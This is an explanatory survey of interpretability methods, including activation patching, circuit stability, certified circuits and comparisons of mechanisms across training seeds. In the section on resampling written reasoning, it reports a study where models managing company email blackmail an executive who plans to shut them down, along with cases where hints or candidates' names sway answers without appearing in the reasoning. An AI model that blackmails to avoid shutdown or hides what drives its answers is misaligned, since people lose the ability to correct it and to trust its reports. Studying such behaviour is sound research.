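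A backup may not belong in an explanation of the original answer. A head that does almost nothing until another one fails affects what the network would do when damaged, but it had little to do with writing "Mary" in the undisturbed run. If S and H are both active on the beach photograph and either would be enough, both contributed to the answer. In both cases, removing either component alone can leave the answer unchanged, while removing both changes it. Telling the cases apart requires looking at what the components do in the undisturbed run.

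### Replacing activity with activity from another input

Activation patching uses activity that the network itself has produced. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes the usual procedure, which starts with two inputs, one that produces the behaviour being studied and one that does not. For the network that labels the cow on the beach "boat", a suitable second input would be the same cow on grass, which it labels correctly.

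1. Run the network on the grass photograph and store the activity of every component.
2. Run it on the beach photograph, but when the calculation reaches component C, replace its activity with the stored value.
3. Let the later components calculate as usual from what they now receive, and record the output.

If x is the beach photograph and x′ the grass one, the indirect effect through C is

IE(C) = f(x, with C set to its activity on x′) − f(x).

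The total effect of changing the photograph is f(x′) − f(x). Suppose the score for "boat" minus the score for "cow" is 4 on the beach and −2 on grass, so the total effect is −6. If patching one filter lowers the difference from 4 to 1, the indirect effect is −3, half the total. The effect is indirect because the network's input is still the beach photograph, and the change of background reaches the output only through C.

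The toy networks show how this differs from switching a unit off. All three output 1 on (1, 1) and 0 on (1, 0), which differ only in whether b is present. The table gives the output on (1, 1) after each intervention.

| Network and unit | Unit switched off | Unit set to its value on (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| P: relu(a + b − 1) | 0 | 0 |
| Q: relu(a) | 0 | 1 |
| Q: relu(a − b) | 1 | 0 |
| R: relu(b) | 0 | 0 |
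| R: relu(b − a) | 1 | 1 |

The two experiments identify different units in Q. Switching off relu(a) destroys the answer, but its activity is the same whether or not b is present, so it can't carry information about b. The unit relu(a − b) carries all of that information, yet switching it off on (1, 1) does nothing because it is already at 0. In R, the information about b travels through relu(b), so patching distinguishes Q from R even on an input where switching off their units gives matching results. If the contrast is (0, 1) instead, the information about a travels through relu(a) in Q and through relu(b − a) in R. From the two contrasts together, a researcher could work out that Q starts with a and uses b to prevent a cancellation.

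This is closer to a path than a list of important components, because it follows a particular difference between two inputs through the network. Zhang and colleagues describe path patching as the same technique applied to the connections between components. To find out whether a sand filter affects the answer through a later unit U, one changes only what U receives from the filter and leaves the filter's other connections alone. Repeating this for other connections can show the route the difference takes.

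The result always depends on which two photographs are compared. A filter that responds to the cow's outline has the same activity on both, so its indirect effect is zero even if the network could not recognise any cow without it. The experiment explains why the network output "boat" here but "cow" on grass, and leaves out whatever the two calculations share. Indirect effects also may not add up to the total effect. If a sand filter passes everything to a later unit, which passes it to the output, each has the full effect, and adding them counts it twice. Backups can also hide an effect. If S and H would each be enough for "boat", patching only one changes nothing, so the researcher has to patch both at once.

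Patching components one at a time takes a separate run for each. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* describes a common approximation that scores all the components together, though less accurately. It multiplies the change in each component's activity between the two inputs by the output's sensitivity to that component. Because this sensitivity can change from one input to the other, the method averages it over several points between them.

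### Activity the network would never produce

All these experiments put the network into states that training did not prepare it for. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that setting weights to zero doesn't remove a component, since later layers still receive a number from it and may respond in ways they never do on ordinary inputs. A large effect could then mean only that the network handles unusual activity badly. Zero is an unusual value for some units, and a network can depend on a unit's constant output without using it to tell pictures apart.

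One reply is to choose a more ordinary replacement, which is why Kim and colleagues used average activity instead of zero. Patching goes further by using a value that the component had on another input. But a normal value in one component can still form an abnormal combination with the rest. On the input (1, 0), both of Q's units equal 1. Replacing the activity of relu(a) with its value on (0, 1), which is 0, gives an output of 0 − 1 = −1. Each unit then has a value that it often takes, but Q never outputs −1 on inputs between 0 and 1.

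Choosing inputs that differ as little as possible makes such combinations less likely but can't rule them out. A researcher can also repeat the experiment with several kinds of replacement. Shah and colleagues found that their formula still predicted well when they scaled components down instead of setting them to zero. This supports using the method to predict the effects of damage. To support a claim about how the network normally reaches its conclusion, it is better to use unaltered inputs. If a certain filter carries the effect of sand, its activity should rise and fall with the amount of sand in new photographs, and the "boat" score should follow. This check can't prove the claim alone, because other components may also respond to sand, but it can expose an effect that exists only in a damaged network.

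### Resampling written reasoning

Many language models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Each word becomes part of the input for the next, so the text is an intermediate step in producing the answer. People can read and change it without access to the weights.

In *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) delete one step at a time from a single finished text. After each deletion, they measure how likely the model would be to write each later step exactly as it did, and fit a linear formula to the results. In tests with four models and five sets of questions, their scores matched the models' behaviour better than earlier methods did. Because the model writes nothing new, the procedure is fast but can't show what the model would have written without the deleted step. Rege similarly distinguished replaying recorded data from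 letting an altered system continue.

In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) test how a sentence affects a model's final decision by keeping everything before that sentence and having the model write the rest again 100 times. They then compare the decisions when the new sentence has a different meaning with the decisions when the original sentence is in place. Models often return to a deleted idea a few sentences later, so Macar and colleagues keep resampling until the idea no longer comes back. They call the number of attempts the sentence's resilience, and they measure the sentence's effect using only texts in which the idea never returns.

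They applied this to a fictional scenario in which a model managing a company's email learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. They collected 20 texts from each of four models, all ending in blackmail. Sentences that gave survival as a reason were the easiest to remove, typically after one to four attempts, and removing them hardly changed the rate of blackmail or any other outcome. Sentences that set out a plan were harder to remove and had larger effects.

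A stated motive can therefore have little influence on what a model does next. Macar and colleagues call this a null finding because they studied only the text. Something inside the network that works like a wish to survive could influence every planning sentence without being mentioned in any of them. Deleting the sentences that do mention survival would then make no difference.

They also found that the problem with unnatural activity has a counterpart in text. To discourage blackmail, they inserted sentences expressing doubt or ethical concerns. Sentences written by people or taken from other texts had little effect. Suitable sentences chosen from those the model itself produced at that point had much larger effects, and in some cases stopped the blackmail altogether. A researcher who tried only handwritten sentences might have concluded that doubts have no influence on the decision.

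Macar and colleagues ran another experiment, which resembles activation patching but moves text instead of internal activity. They gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint toward a wrong answer, such as a remark that a professor favours B. They selected 40 questions on which the hint raised the rate of the wrong answer by at least ten percentage points, and for each they chose a text that reached that answer without mentioning the hint. They then moved the text's opening sentences to a prompt without the hint and let the model finish. The more sentences they moved, the more often the model gave the wrong answer, usually without a sudden jump at any one sentence.

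They conclude that the hint nudges many small choices throughout the text. Some of the rise would have happened without the hint, because they chose texts that ended in the wrong answer, and the first half of such a text is likely to favour that answer anyway. A comparison across all their texts, which avoids this problem, found that models wrote "Wait", which often signals second thoughts, 30% less often when they had seen a hint.

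Names on job applications had a similar effect. Macar and colleagues gave a model identical résumés under names suggesting a Black woman or a White man. Such models almost never mention ethnicity or gender in their reasoning, but the name changed which points the model raised about the candidate. On average, these differences accounted for 77.5% of the name's effect on the decision, although the link was statistically significant for only five of the eight résumés. That figure comes from a regression on which sentences appeared, without resampling, so it is weaker evidence of cause than the experiments.

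Something can therefore influence the answer through the written steps without being mentioned in them, and a reason given in the steps may have no influence on the answer. Macar and colleagues expect the steps to be more informative when a problem is too hard for the model to solve in a single pass, since it then has to write down intermediate results to use them. Wei and colleagues cite evidence that written reasoning may be more faithful on harder tasks, but also that larger models may rely less on it.

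Even if the written reasoning were complete and accurate, it would not show how the network produced each word. Two models could write the same sentences using different attention heads. But resampling can narrow the search for the components responsible. If it shows that the decision to blackmail depends on one planning sentence, a researcher can patch the network's activity where that sentence begins and look for the components that lead the network to write a threat instead of an appeal.

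## How much an internal explanation changes when it is estimated again

Patching the same filter with the same two photographs always gives the same effect. But researchers usually want to explain a behaviour, such as labelling cows on beaches "boat", so they average each component's effect over many photographs and keep the components with the largest averages. The result is called a circuit, a small set of components or connections that they hold responsible for the behaviour. They might have found a different circuit with other photographs.

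### From single effects to a circuit

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, argue that a circuit is a statistical estimate and needs a measure of uncertainty like any other. They study edges, the connections that carry one component's output to a later one. For each edge e, the target quantity is

μₑ = E[IE(e, x, x′)],

the indirect effect from the previous section, averaged over all the pairs of an input x and a comparison input x′ that represent the behaviour. Researchers have only a sample of these pairs, so they use the sample average. Then they apply a cut-off, which can turn a small change in the averages into a large change in the circuit. In this invented example, the search keeps the three highest-scoring edges.

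| Edge | Average on one set of prompts | Average on another set |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| C | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| D | 0.40 | 0.42 |

The Jaccard index of two circuits is the number of edges in both divided by the number in at least one. For example, a circuit with edges A, B and C and another with edges A, B and D have an index of 2/4 = 0.5. If two circuits are the same size, an index of 0.8 means that they share 89% of their edges, and an index of 0.33 means that they share about half. No average changed by more than 0.03.

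### Repeating the search

To find out how much a circuit depends on the sample, a researcher can use the bootstrap, a standard statistical method.

1. From the N prompts used in the search, draw N at random with replacement. Some prompts will appear several times, and about 37% will not appear at all.
2. Run the whole search again on the new set, including the cut-off.
3. Repeat this at least 100 times.
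4. Compute the Jaccard index for every pair of circuits and take the average.

Méloux and colleagues did this with 100 resampled datasets for GPT-2 small and two versions of Meta's Llama-3.2-1B, one of them trained further to follow instructions. The models had to complete the "Mary and John" sentences from the previous section, name a year later than one in the prompt, or choose a verb form that agrees with a noun. The table shows the average overlap and, in brackets, the circuit error, which is the share of prompts on which the circuit alone gives a different answer from the full model.

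| Task | GPT-2 small | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 0.67 (0.11) | 0.39 (0.66) | 0.34 (0.69) |
| Years | – | 0.42 (0.21) | 0.33 (0.21) |
| Verbs | 1.00 (0.08) | 0.66 (0.80) | 0.69 (0.75) |

The average overlap is 0.56. This is far above chance, since two random sets of 20 edges from the 32,491 in GPT-2 small would rarely share even one. But it is low for something researchers often present as the mechanism behind a behaviour.

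On the name task, the Llama circuits disagreed with the full model on about two thirds of the prompts, so they were poor explanations even before anyone resampled the data. The year task is better evidence of instability, because those circuits matched the model on 79% of prompts but shared only 50% to 60% of their edges. GPT-2 small probably has perfect overlap on verbs because its circuits have a single edge, as the search found on the original prompts.

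Rewording the prompts changed the circuits less than bootstrap resampling did. On the name and year tasks, the average overlap was 0.80 with reworded prompts and 0.43 with resampling. Méloux and colleagues take this as a sign that the general mechanism is more stable than the individual edges. The comparison may not be entirely fair, though, because the circuits from reworded prompts also had much lower errors (0.16 instead of 0.66 for Llama-3.2-1B on names).

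### Where the variation comes from

Part of the variation is real, because an edge can matter more for one prompt than for another. When Méloux and colleagues computed exact effects in GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often about half its average. They then used edge attribution patching (EAP), the simplest form of the previous section's fast approximation, applied to edges. EAP's scores had smaller standard deviations than the exact effects, but their averages were smaller by a larger factor, so the standard deviation often exceeded the average.

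Averaging over more prompts reduces both kinds of variation. With 100 independent prompts, the standard error of an edge's average is about 5% of the average if the standard deviation is half the average, and 10% if the two are equal. That is precise enough to identify an edge far above the cut-off, but often not to rank the edges close to it.

The explanation also depends on the choice of settings. Méloux and colleagues produced 330 circuits for the year task in GPT-2 small by varying the data and several settings at once. Only 464 of the 32,491 edges appeared in any circuit. About half of those appeared in at least a tenth of the circuits, and a handful in more than 80%. The circuits seem to share a small set of stable edges, while the others vary. The Jaccard index can't show this pattern because it counts all edges equally.

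The instruction-trained Llama model gives a more extreme case on the same task. One combination of settings gave a circuit of 10 edges and another gave one of 28, with an overlap of 0.086, or three shared edges. Their errors were nearly equal, at 0.20 and 0.19. But five settings, which kept between 10 and 23 edges, all had an error of 0.20, so the error may be a poor guide to whether a search kept the right edges.

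All these circuits were found using approximate scores, so it is unclear how much steadier they would be with exact scores. Some ambiguity might remain even with exact scores and unlimited prompts, because several different circuits can satisfy the same criteria equally well. Méloux and colleagues note that instability is consistent with this ambiguity but doesn't prove it.

### A better approximation

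*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) traces some of the instability to EAP-IG, the version of EAP that Méloux and colleagues used for their main results. EAP-IG averages the output's sensitivity to an edge over several steps from one input to the other, weighting every step equally, even those in which the edge's activity doesn't change.

Wu and colleagues' method, CEAP, multiplies the sensitivity at each step by the change in activity during that step, then adds up the results. Suppose an edge's activity stays at 0 in the first of two steps and rises to 1 in the second, while the output's sensitivity to it is 4 in the first step and 1 in the second. EAP-IG gives the edge a score of 1 × (4 + 1)/2 = 2.5. CEAP gives it 4 × 0 + 1 × 1 = 1, which is what the edge contributed. When the output is a sum of separate contributions, EAP-IG can rank them in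 the wrong order, but they prove that CEAP ranks them in the same order as patching them one at a time would.

They tested both methods on four language models and the same three tasks. For each task, they drew four sets of 1,000 prompts from about 10,000 and compared the resulting circuits. CEAP's circuits overlapped with one another at least as much as EAP-IG's did, but they were not consistently better at reproducing the model's behaviour. So a better approximation can reduce the variation due to resampling. It is harder to judge how much it would raise the overlaps in the table above, because four circuits give only six pairwise comparisons and Wu and colleagues analysed each sentence pattern separately.

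### Different wording, different circuit

Wu and colleagues analysed the sentence patterns separately because they found that GPT-2 small uses different circuits for different patterns. When they found a circuit for each prompt in the verb task, the circuits fell into two groups according to sentence pattern, and the two groups shared almost no edges.

In one case, Wu and colleagues took the circuit for "The senators like to watch television shows and" and used it on a prompt that began "The teachers the parent". The full model gave the correct verb form 12 percentage points more probability than the wrong one, but the circuit gave the wrong form 22 points more than the correct one. They conclude that it may be impossible to find one circuit that covers a whole task, since people can phrase it in countless ways.

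They also examined models trained to have mostly zero weights, which earlier researchers had found to have smaller circuits. These models still used different circuits for different patterns. The average overlap between these circuits, in a task about closing quotation marks in computer code, was 0.31 in one such model and 0.37 in an ordinary model of similar quality.

This seems to conflict with the finding that rewording changes circuits less than resampling. The results may differ because Méloux and colleagues averaged over many prompts before choosing a circuit, while Wu and colleagues compared circuits for single prompts. An average over several sentence patterns can be stable without describing any of them well. Rewording also doesn't always change a sentence's structure. Someone explaining one answer should therefore check the circuit on prompts with the same structure as the original,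 and treat other structures as a separate question.

### Poor scores on single prompts

A circuit that reproduces a model's behaviour well on average can score terribly on a few prompts. Wu and colleagues call this variation "largely benign". They measure a circuit's unfaithfulness on one prompt as

U = |1 − Q_circuit/Q_model|,

where Q is the change in the output when the comparison prompt is replaced with the original. A perfect circuit has a U of 0. In the verb task, most prompts with one sentence pattern had low values, but one reached about 20.

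The reason is usually that Q_model is close to zero. Suppose Q is 2.00 for the model and 1.80 for the circuit on one prompt, and 0.01 and 0.11 on another. U is 0.1 on the first prompt and 10 on the second, although the gap between circuit and model is smaller on the second. Wu and colleagues recommend adding up Q over all prompts before taking the ratio. Here the ratio is 1.91/2.01, so the unfaithfulness is 0.05. This slightly understates the circuit's unfaithfulness, because its errors on the two prompts have opposite signs and partly cancel.

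The argument is convincing for claims about a whole set of prompts, but less so for a single decision, because a gap of 0.1 is enough to reverse the answer if the model only narrowly preferred it. An investigator should report that gap and check whether the circuit gives the same answer as the model.

### Keeping only the stable components

Resampling can also help decide which components belong in the circuit. In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) delete a random selection of the examples, run the search on the rest, and repeat this 1,000 times. They include a component if they can be confident that the search selects it more than 95% of the time. They leave out components that the search nearly always rejects and those that it selects inconsistently.

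This gives a mathematical guarantee. The experiments on image classifiers used 50 photographs per class, and each run deleted each photograph with a probability of 60%. Changing one photograph can affect only the 40% of runs that kept it, so a component selected in more than 95% of runs would still be selected in more than 55%. Changing two could affect 64% of runs and cost the component its majority, so the guarantee covers only one change. According to the theorem, the component would stay in the circuit, but the proof shows only that a majority of runs would still select it, and staying in the circuit requires 95%.

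Deleting more examples gives a stronger guarantee. In one language task, Anani and colleagues deleted 99% of the prompts in each run and could guarantee stability against 59 changes. But they had only 100 prompts, so each run used one prompt on average.

Anani and colleagues repeated the procedure with 40 different seeds on 100 classes of photograph, and the certified circuits had a mean overlap of 0.973. The seeds only determined which photographs were deleted. The trained network and the original photographs stayed the same, so the figure shows that 1,000 deletions are enough for a repeatable result. It does not measure how much circuits differ between networks trained with different seeds, and they report no matching figure for ordinary circuits. In a harder test, they repeated the search on photographs from other collections. The certified circuits generally overlapped more than ordinary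 ones, though both varied widely on one collection.

The certified circuits were also much more accurate than the full network on ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs chosen because they fool classifiers. The circuits were right 94% of the time and the full network 7%. Anani and colleagues see this as evidence that the circuits capture the intended concept. However, they tested each circuit only on photographs of its own class, and removing components that support other classes can make the network choose that class more often. If the full network mistakes a cow for a boat and the circuit does not, the circuit leaves out whatever caused the mistake, which is what an investigator needs to find.

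### Searching a random network

An explanation can be highly stable and still meaningless. Méloux and colleagues warn of "dead salmon" artefacts, the subject of an earlier paper, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025). The name comes from a neuroscience study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Without a correction for the thousands of comparisons, the analysis produced false signs of brain activity.

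The corresponding test for a neural network is to replace its trained weights with random ones and run the whole explanation method again. A search that always keeps the top 20 edges will return 20 edges from a random network too, so finding a circuit doesn't by itself show that the network learned anything. Resampling the prompts might not reveal this problem, because the same edges could score highest every time even in a random network.

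The researcher therefore needs to compare a measure of the circuit's quality. Suppose a circuit reproduces 85% of the change in a trained network's output. If the best circuits of the same size in 200 randomised copies reproduce at most 40%, chance and the network's architecture are unlikely to explain the result. If many of them reach 80%, the 85% is weak evidence that training produced this circuit. Here, statistics over many variants do help to answer question C, by providing a standard for judging an explanation of one network. But this standard is low, since a circuit can easily beat those in random networks and still be the wrong explanation.

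### Refitting a sparse autoencoder

Some explanations use features instead of filters or attention heads. To find these features, researchers train a sparse autoencoder, a small separate network that expresses the main network's internal activity as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Ideally, each direction is a feature with a recognisable meaning, such as tennis or jazz. Because the autoencoder is also trained, training it again can produce different features even if the main network stays the same.

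Earlier studies had found that autoencoders differing only in their seed learn partly different features. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) studied the effect of changing the dictionary size or the training data. They trained autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 features on two embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers. They counted two features as a match if the cosine similarity between their directions was at least 0.7, where 1 means identical.

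Peng and colleagues found that about 70% of the features in a dictionary of 4,096 features had a match in every larger dictionary. When they instead trained dictionaries of 16,384 features on different collections of text, 26% to 59% of the features matched. At most 15% of the directions found by principal component analysis did. They propose that the models contain a fixed set of basic features, and that larger dictionaries recover more of them, starting with the most common.

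A similarity of 0.7 is an angle of about 45 degrees. Unrelated directions in these models would be nearly at right angles, so the matches are not due to chance. Two matching features may still respond to different things, though. Common features were more likely to recur than rare ones, which is a problem for explaining unusual mistakes, since they may depend on rare features. Even when a feature recurs in every dictionary, researchers need an intervention to show that the network uses it.

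### What to report

A careful report of an internal explanation should state the following.

- Which trained network it concerns, and which inputs and kinds of wording it covers.
- What the comparison inputs were and what replaced the original activity. Méloux and colleagues recommend varying the comparison, because the circuits they found changed with the amount of noise they added to the input.
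- Whether the effects are exact or approximate, where the cut-off was, and how the circuit changes under other reasonable settings.
- How much the circuits overlap when the whole search is repeated on resampled inputs, along with their size and error. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest a minimum overlap of 0.8 over at least 100 resamples. Of the eight results in the table above, only the one for GPT-2 small on verbs reaches it.
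- How often each component was selected, so that readers can distinguish the core from the fringe.
- How the same search performs on randomised networks.
- For a single decision, whether the circuit gives the network's actual answer, and how far its score is from the network's.

For the cow on the beach, such a report might list 12 filters that account for most of the difference between the beach photograph and one of the same cow on grass. It might also show that nine of them appeared in at least 95 of 100 repeated searches, while the other three appeared or not depending on the cut-off. A researcher could then rely on the nine when planning a repair and test the other three further.

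## Whether models that give the same answers compute them the same way

Researchers often can't inspect the network that gave an answer, perhaps because its owner won't release the weights. They may be able to study other networks from the same training procedure that give the same answer, but this works only if the networks share a mechanism. The toy networks P and Q showed that networks can give the same answers through different mechanisms. Because P and Q were invented, we can't use them to estimate how often trained networks differ in this way.

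### Two systems with identical behaviour

*Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) starts with two systems of four units, each either on or off. The first is a recurrent network, whose units feed back into one another. Each unit takes input from the other three and computes whether an odd number of them are on, with 78% to 85% accuracy. The second is a feed-forward chain, in which each unit copies the one before it with 69.7% accuracy.

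An experimenter sets the first unit, lets the system update twice, and reads an output unit. In the chain, the signal passes through two copying steps, so the output matches the input if both copies are right or both are wrong. This happens with probability 0.697² + 0.303² ≈ 0.578. In the recurrent network, the signal travels through all three other units, and the effects of their starting states cancel. The output matches the input with exactly the same probability from each of the 16 possible starting states. An experimenter therefore cannot use these trials to tell which system produced them, however many are run.

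If a sensor misreads one trial in ten, recording one suitable internal unit gives odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the right system after about 17 trials. Recording all four units gives the same odds after about four trials.

The two systems behave the same only after two updates, so reading the output after one or three would distinguish them. But He and colleagues prove that, for any delay the experimenter picks in advance, every recurrent network of this kind has a feed-forward counterpart that behaves the same at that delay.

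Recording only some of a network's units can also fail to show how tightly the network is connected. One measure of this is integrated information, a quantity from a theory of consciousness that is zero if some part can be disconnected without loss. It is 0.28 bits for the recurrent network and 0 for the chain. In one case, one-step recordings of three of the four units were compatible with values from 0 to 1.13 bits, and more trials could not narrow that range.

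### How many trials a claim needs

He and colleagues turn this into a general rule. Suppose a researcher wants to establish some claim about a mechanism, and the claim is true. The difficulty depends on the most similar mechanism for which the claim would be false. They define the information distance as

D* = max_w min_θ′ Σₐ wₐ KL(Pₐ(θ) ‖ Pₐ(θ′)).

Here θ is the actual mechanism, and θ′ is any mechanism that would make the claim false. Each a is a kind of experiment, wₐ is the share of trials the researcher spends on it, and Pₐ gives the probabilities of its outcomes. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average evidence per trial for θ over θ′, measured as the logarithm of how much more probable θ makes the result than θ′ does. D* is the average evidence per trial against the θ′ that is hardest to rule out, when the researcher divides the trials among the experiments in the best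 way.

If D* is zero, as for the behavioural trials above, a method that wrongly asserts false claims at most 5% of the time will also assert the true one at most 5% of the time, however many trials it uses. If D* is positive, any method sure to establish the claim in the end needs on average at least

log(1/α)/D*

trials, where α is the permitted chance of asserting a false claim. For α = 0.05, the numerator is about 3.0.

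If a certain set of units carries the answer in 94% of cases, the closest rival to the claim that it does so in more than 90% is a rate of exactly 90%. Each success slightly favours the true rate over 90%, and each failure counts against it, so the average evidence per trial is 0.94 ln(0.94/0.90) + 0.06 ln(0.06/0.10) ≈ 0.0102. Testing the claim therefore takes at least 3.0/0.0102, or about 293 trials.

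The table compares this minimum with the median number that He and colleagues' own method needed in one small network.

| True success rate | Minimum average number of trials | Median number used |
|---|---|---|
| 94% | 293 | 1,280 |
| 92% | 1,260 | 5,810 |
| 91% | 5,230 | 22,500 |
| 90.5% | 21,200 | 83,700 |

If the true rate is half as far above the 90% threshold, establishing the claim takes about four times as many trials. The method keeps a running score for each candidate set, comparing how well a rate above 90% fits the results with how well the best alternative fits. The researcher can assert the claim once the average score across the sets reaches 20. They can check after every trial and stop as soon as this happens without raising the error rate above 5%. The average is enough because the claim requires only one good set, and one very high score can raise the average to 20.

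### Equal accuracy with different circuits

To find out whether trained networks differ in this way, He and colleagues trained 30 recurrent networks, each with six internal units, to read a string of zeros and ones and track whether the number of ones so far was odd. All 30 were 100% accurate. The researchers then used a form of activation patching, in which they ran a network on two different openings and replaced some units' activity from the first with the same units' activity from the second. The patch succeeded if the network went on to give the answer that the second opening called for.

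A network's circuit size is the smallest number of units for which this works more than 90% of the time. Ten of the networks had a circuit size of two, 19 had a circuit size of three, and one had a circuit size of four. These networks are small enough to test every set of units in all 512 possible situations, so sampling error can't explain the differences.

The researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-2 small and five models of the same architecture that differ from each other only in their training seed. The models had to complete the "Mary and John" sentences. The researchers replaced the output of attention heads at the last word, choosing from the 14 most influential heads in each model. The success rates below are for the best pair of heads.

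| Model | Accuracy | Best pair | Heads needed for over 90% | Heads needed for over 95% | Layers of the smallest set for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 99.6% | 46.6% | 3 | 4 | 7, 8, 8 |
| Seed 21 | 99.2% | 96.3% | 2 | 2 | 8, 10 |
| Seed 49 | 98.9% | 90.7% | 2 | 3 | 8, 10 |
| Seed 81 | 99.7% | 97.5% | 2 | 2 | 8, 10 |
| Seed 343 | 99.5% | 90.5% | 2 | 3 | 8, 10 |
| Seed 777 | 99.8% | 95.6% | 2 | 2 | 8, 9 |

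At the stricter threshold of 95%, models that differ only in their seed need either two heads or three. Part of this difference comes from the threshold rather than the models' design. The best pair of heads succeeds 90.7% of the time in one model and 95.6% in another, so only the first is counted as needing a third head. One of these models went from needing two heads to three and back during the second half of its training, while its accuracy hardly changed.

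GPT-2 small is a clearer exception, because its best pair succeeds less than half the time. But OpenAI trained it separately, and the other five models scale part of the attention calculation differently, so the seed is not the only possible cause of the difference.

The last column, by contrast, shows a similarity among the five models that share a recipe. In four of them, the pair consists of one head in layer 8 and one in layer 10, and in the fifth the layers are 8 and 9. Circuit size alone would not reveal this similarity, nor would it distinguish two pairs of heads that do different things.

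### Testing the claims in larger models

Nobody can test every set of attention heads in a large language model on every prompt, so a claim about a circuit has to rest on a sample. He et al. tested their method on seven models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters, using up to three tasks for each.

1. Search all the heads for small sets that seem to carry the answer.
2. Estimate each set's success rate in a pilot.
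3. Write down the claim, such as "at most three heads are enough for a success rate above 90%", along with the sets to be tested and a prediction of how many trials it will take.
4. Run new trials, each with a randomly drawn pair of prompts, until the score is high enough or the budget runs out.
5. Check the successful set on a separate sample.

The audit covered 223 claims and certified 220, using between 32 and about 45,000 trials for each. In 89% of cases, the number of trials fell within the range predicted with 80% confidence. Every certified set also passed the separate check, although a few mistakes among the 220 would not have been surprising, since each certificate allows a 5% chance of error.

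A claim that no smaller set is enough takes far more trials to establish, because the researcher has to rule out every smaller set. Testing took roughly a thousand trials for all the single heads in a model and 100,000 to 300,000 for all the pairs. Where both kinds of claim were established, they gave the exact circuit size. Three Qwen2.5 models were at least 99.9% accurate at recalling the capital of a country. The 1.5-billion-parameter model needed exactly two heads, while the 0.5- and 3-billion-parameter models each needed three. Accuracy is therefore a poor guide to circuit size, although this comparison is between models of different sizes, not retrained copies of one model.

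Researchers usually take the simpler approach of estimating a set's success rate on a batch of prompts and accepting the claim if the estimate exceeds the threshold. He and colleagues tested this approach on false claims, where the true rate was half a percentage point below the threshold. The approach accepted these claims 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% of the time with 2,000. A rate near 90% measured on 100 prompts has a standard error of three percentage points, so these mistakes are not surprising. Their own method accepted none of the false claims in 3,600 attempts.

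The problem gets worse when a researcher tries many sets and keeps the best. In six cases from the small recurrent networks where the claim was false, trying every candidate set 32 times and taking the highest rate led to the wrong conclusion at least 87% of the time. Someone who uses such estimates to compare two models may therefore conclude that their circuits differ when they don't, or miss a real difference.

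### Which attention heads recur

Circuit size is a crude summary, so it helps to compare the attention heads themselves. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (Bali, Stanley and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a head in one model has a counterpart in the others. The team trained GPT-like models in 26 configurations, with 50 seeds for each of the smaller ones and five for each of the two versions of GPT-2 small.

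Head 3 in one model can do the same job as head 7 in another, so the researchers couldn't match heads by number. Instead, they recorded how strongly each head attends from every word position to every other on 100 prompts. They compared each head's pattern with those of all the heads in the same layer of a second model and kept the highest similarity. A head's stability is this highest similarity averaged over all the other models, where a similarity of 1 means the patterns are identical.

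In a model with eight layers of eight heads, the average stability was 1.0 in the first layer but about 0.70 in the fifth. The last layers were more stable than the middle ones. The drop in the middle layers was larger in deeper models, and longer prompts also lowered the scores. Letting a head match heads in any layer of the other model raised the scores only slightly.

Attention patterns contain no negative numbers, so even unrelated patterns can have a similarity well above zero, which makes 0.70 less impressive than it may sound. Taking the best match out of eight also tends to raise the figure. Bali and colleagues found that heads in the early and late layers resemble their neighbours more than those in the middle do. A good match is easier to find among similar heads, which may explain part of the difference between layers.

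Stability also depended on how the models were trained. The researchers compared Adam, a common rule for updating the weights, with AdamW, which also shrinks every weight a little at each step. In the deeper models, AdamW made the heads considerably more stable, with almost no effect on how well the models predicted text. Two laboratories could therefore train models that predict text about equally well and still disagree about how repeatable their heads are.

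The residual stream, the running list of numbers that every layer reads and adds to, was more stable than the heads. Bali and colleagues suggest this is how models with different heads can produce similar outputs. But they used different scores for the two, so the size of the gap is hard to interpret. They also report that the unstable heads tend to matter more in later layers, although the correlations were small and noisy.

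All this concerns heads' attention patterns. Two heads could share a pattern but pass on different information, or have different patterns but the same effect on the answer.

### Conflicting explanations of the same prediction

Many studies compare models by the input features that seem to matter, which requires less access to the model than comparing attention heads. These studies often find that equally accurate models rely on different features. The statistician Leo Breiman named the existence of many such models the Rashomon effect in 2001.

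In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained sets of 100 networks on each of five datasets, varying the starting weights, the order of the data, the random pattern of dropout, or all three at once. They measured how many of the most important features were shared by pairs of networks that were about equally accurate and predicted the same class for the same input. Varying the starting weights generally gave the least overlap on three datasets of numerical measurements, while the source of the randomness made less difference on images. Sets with more equally accurate models did not necessarily have less overlap.

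*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) used SHAP to score the features in models of different types. When two models made the same predictions, their feature rankings disagreed substantially (a rank correlation below 0.5) in 35.4% of comparisons. In one example, a model made of decision trees and a logistic regression both rate a defendant as high-risk, but the first gives most weight to prior convictions and the second to age. Models of the same type mostly agreed, so the disagreement reflects the choice of model type more than random variation between training runs.

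Apicella and colleagues caution that differing scores are not conclusive evidence that such models reach the same answer by different mechanisms. In an invented example, two features a and b always have the same value in the data, either 0 or 1. One model computes 3a + b, another computes a + 3b, and both answer "yes" if the total exceeds 2, so they agree on every example. When both features are 1, their Shapley values are 3 and 1 in the first model but 1 and 3 in the second, even though both models do the same kind of calculation, a weighted sum.

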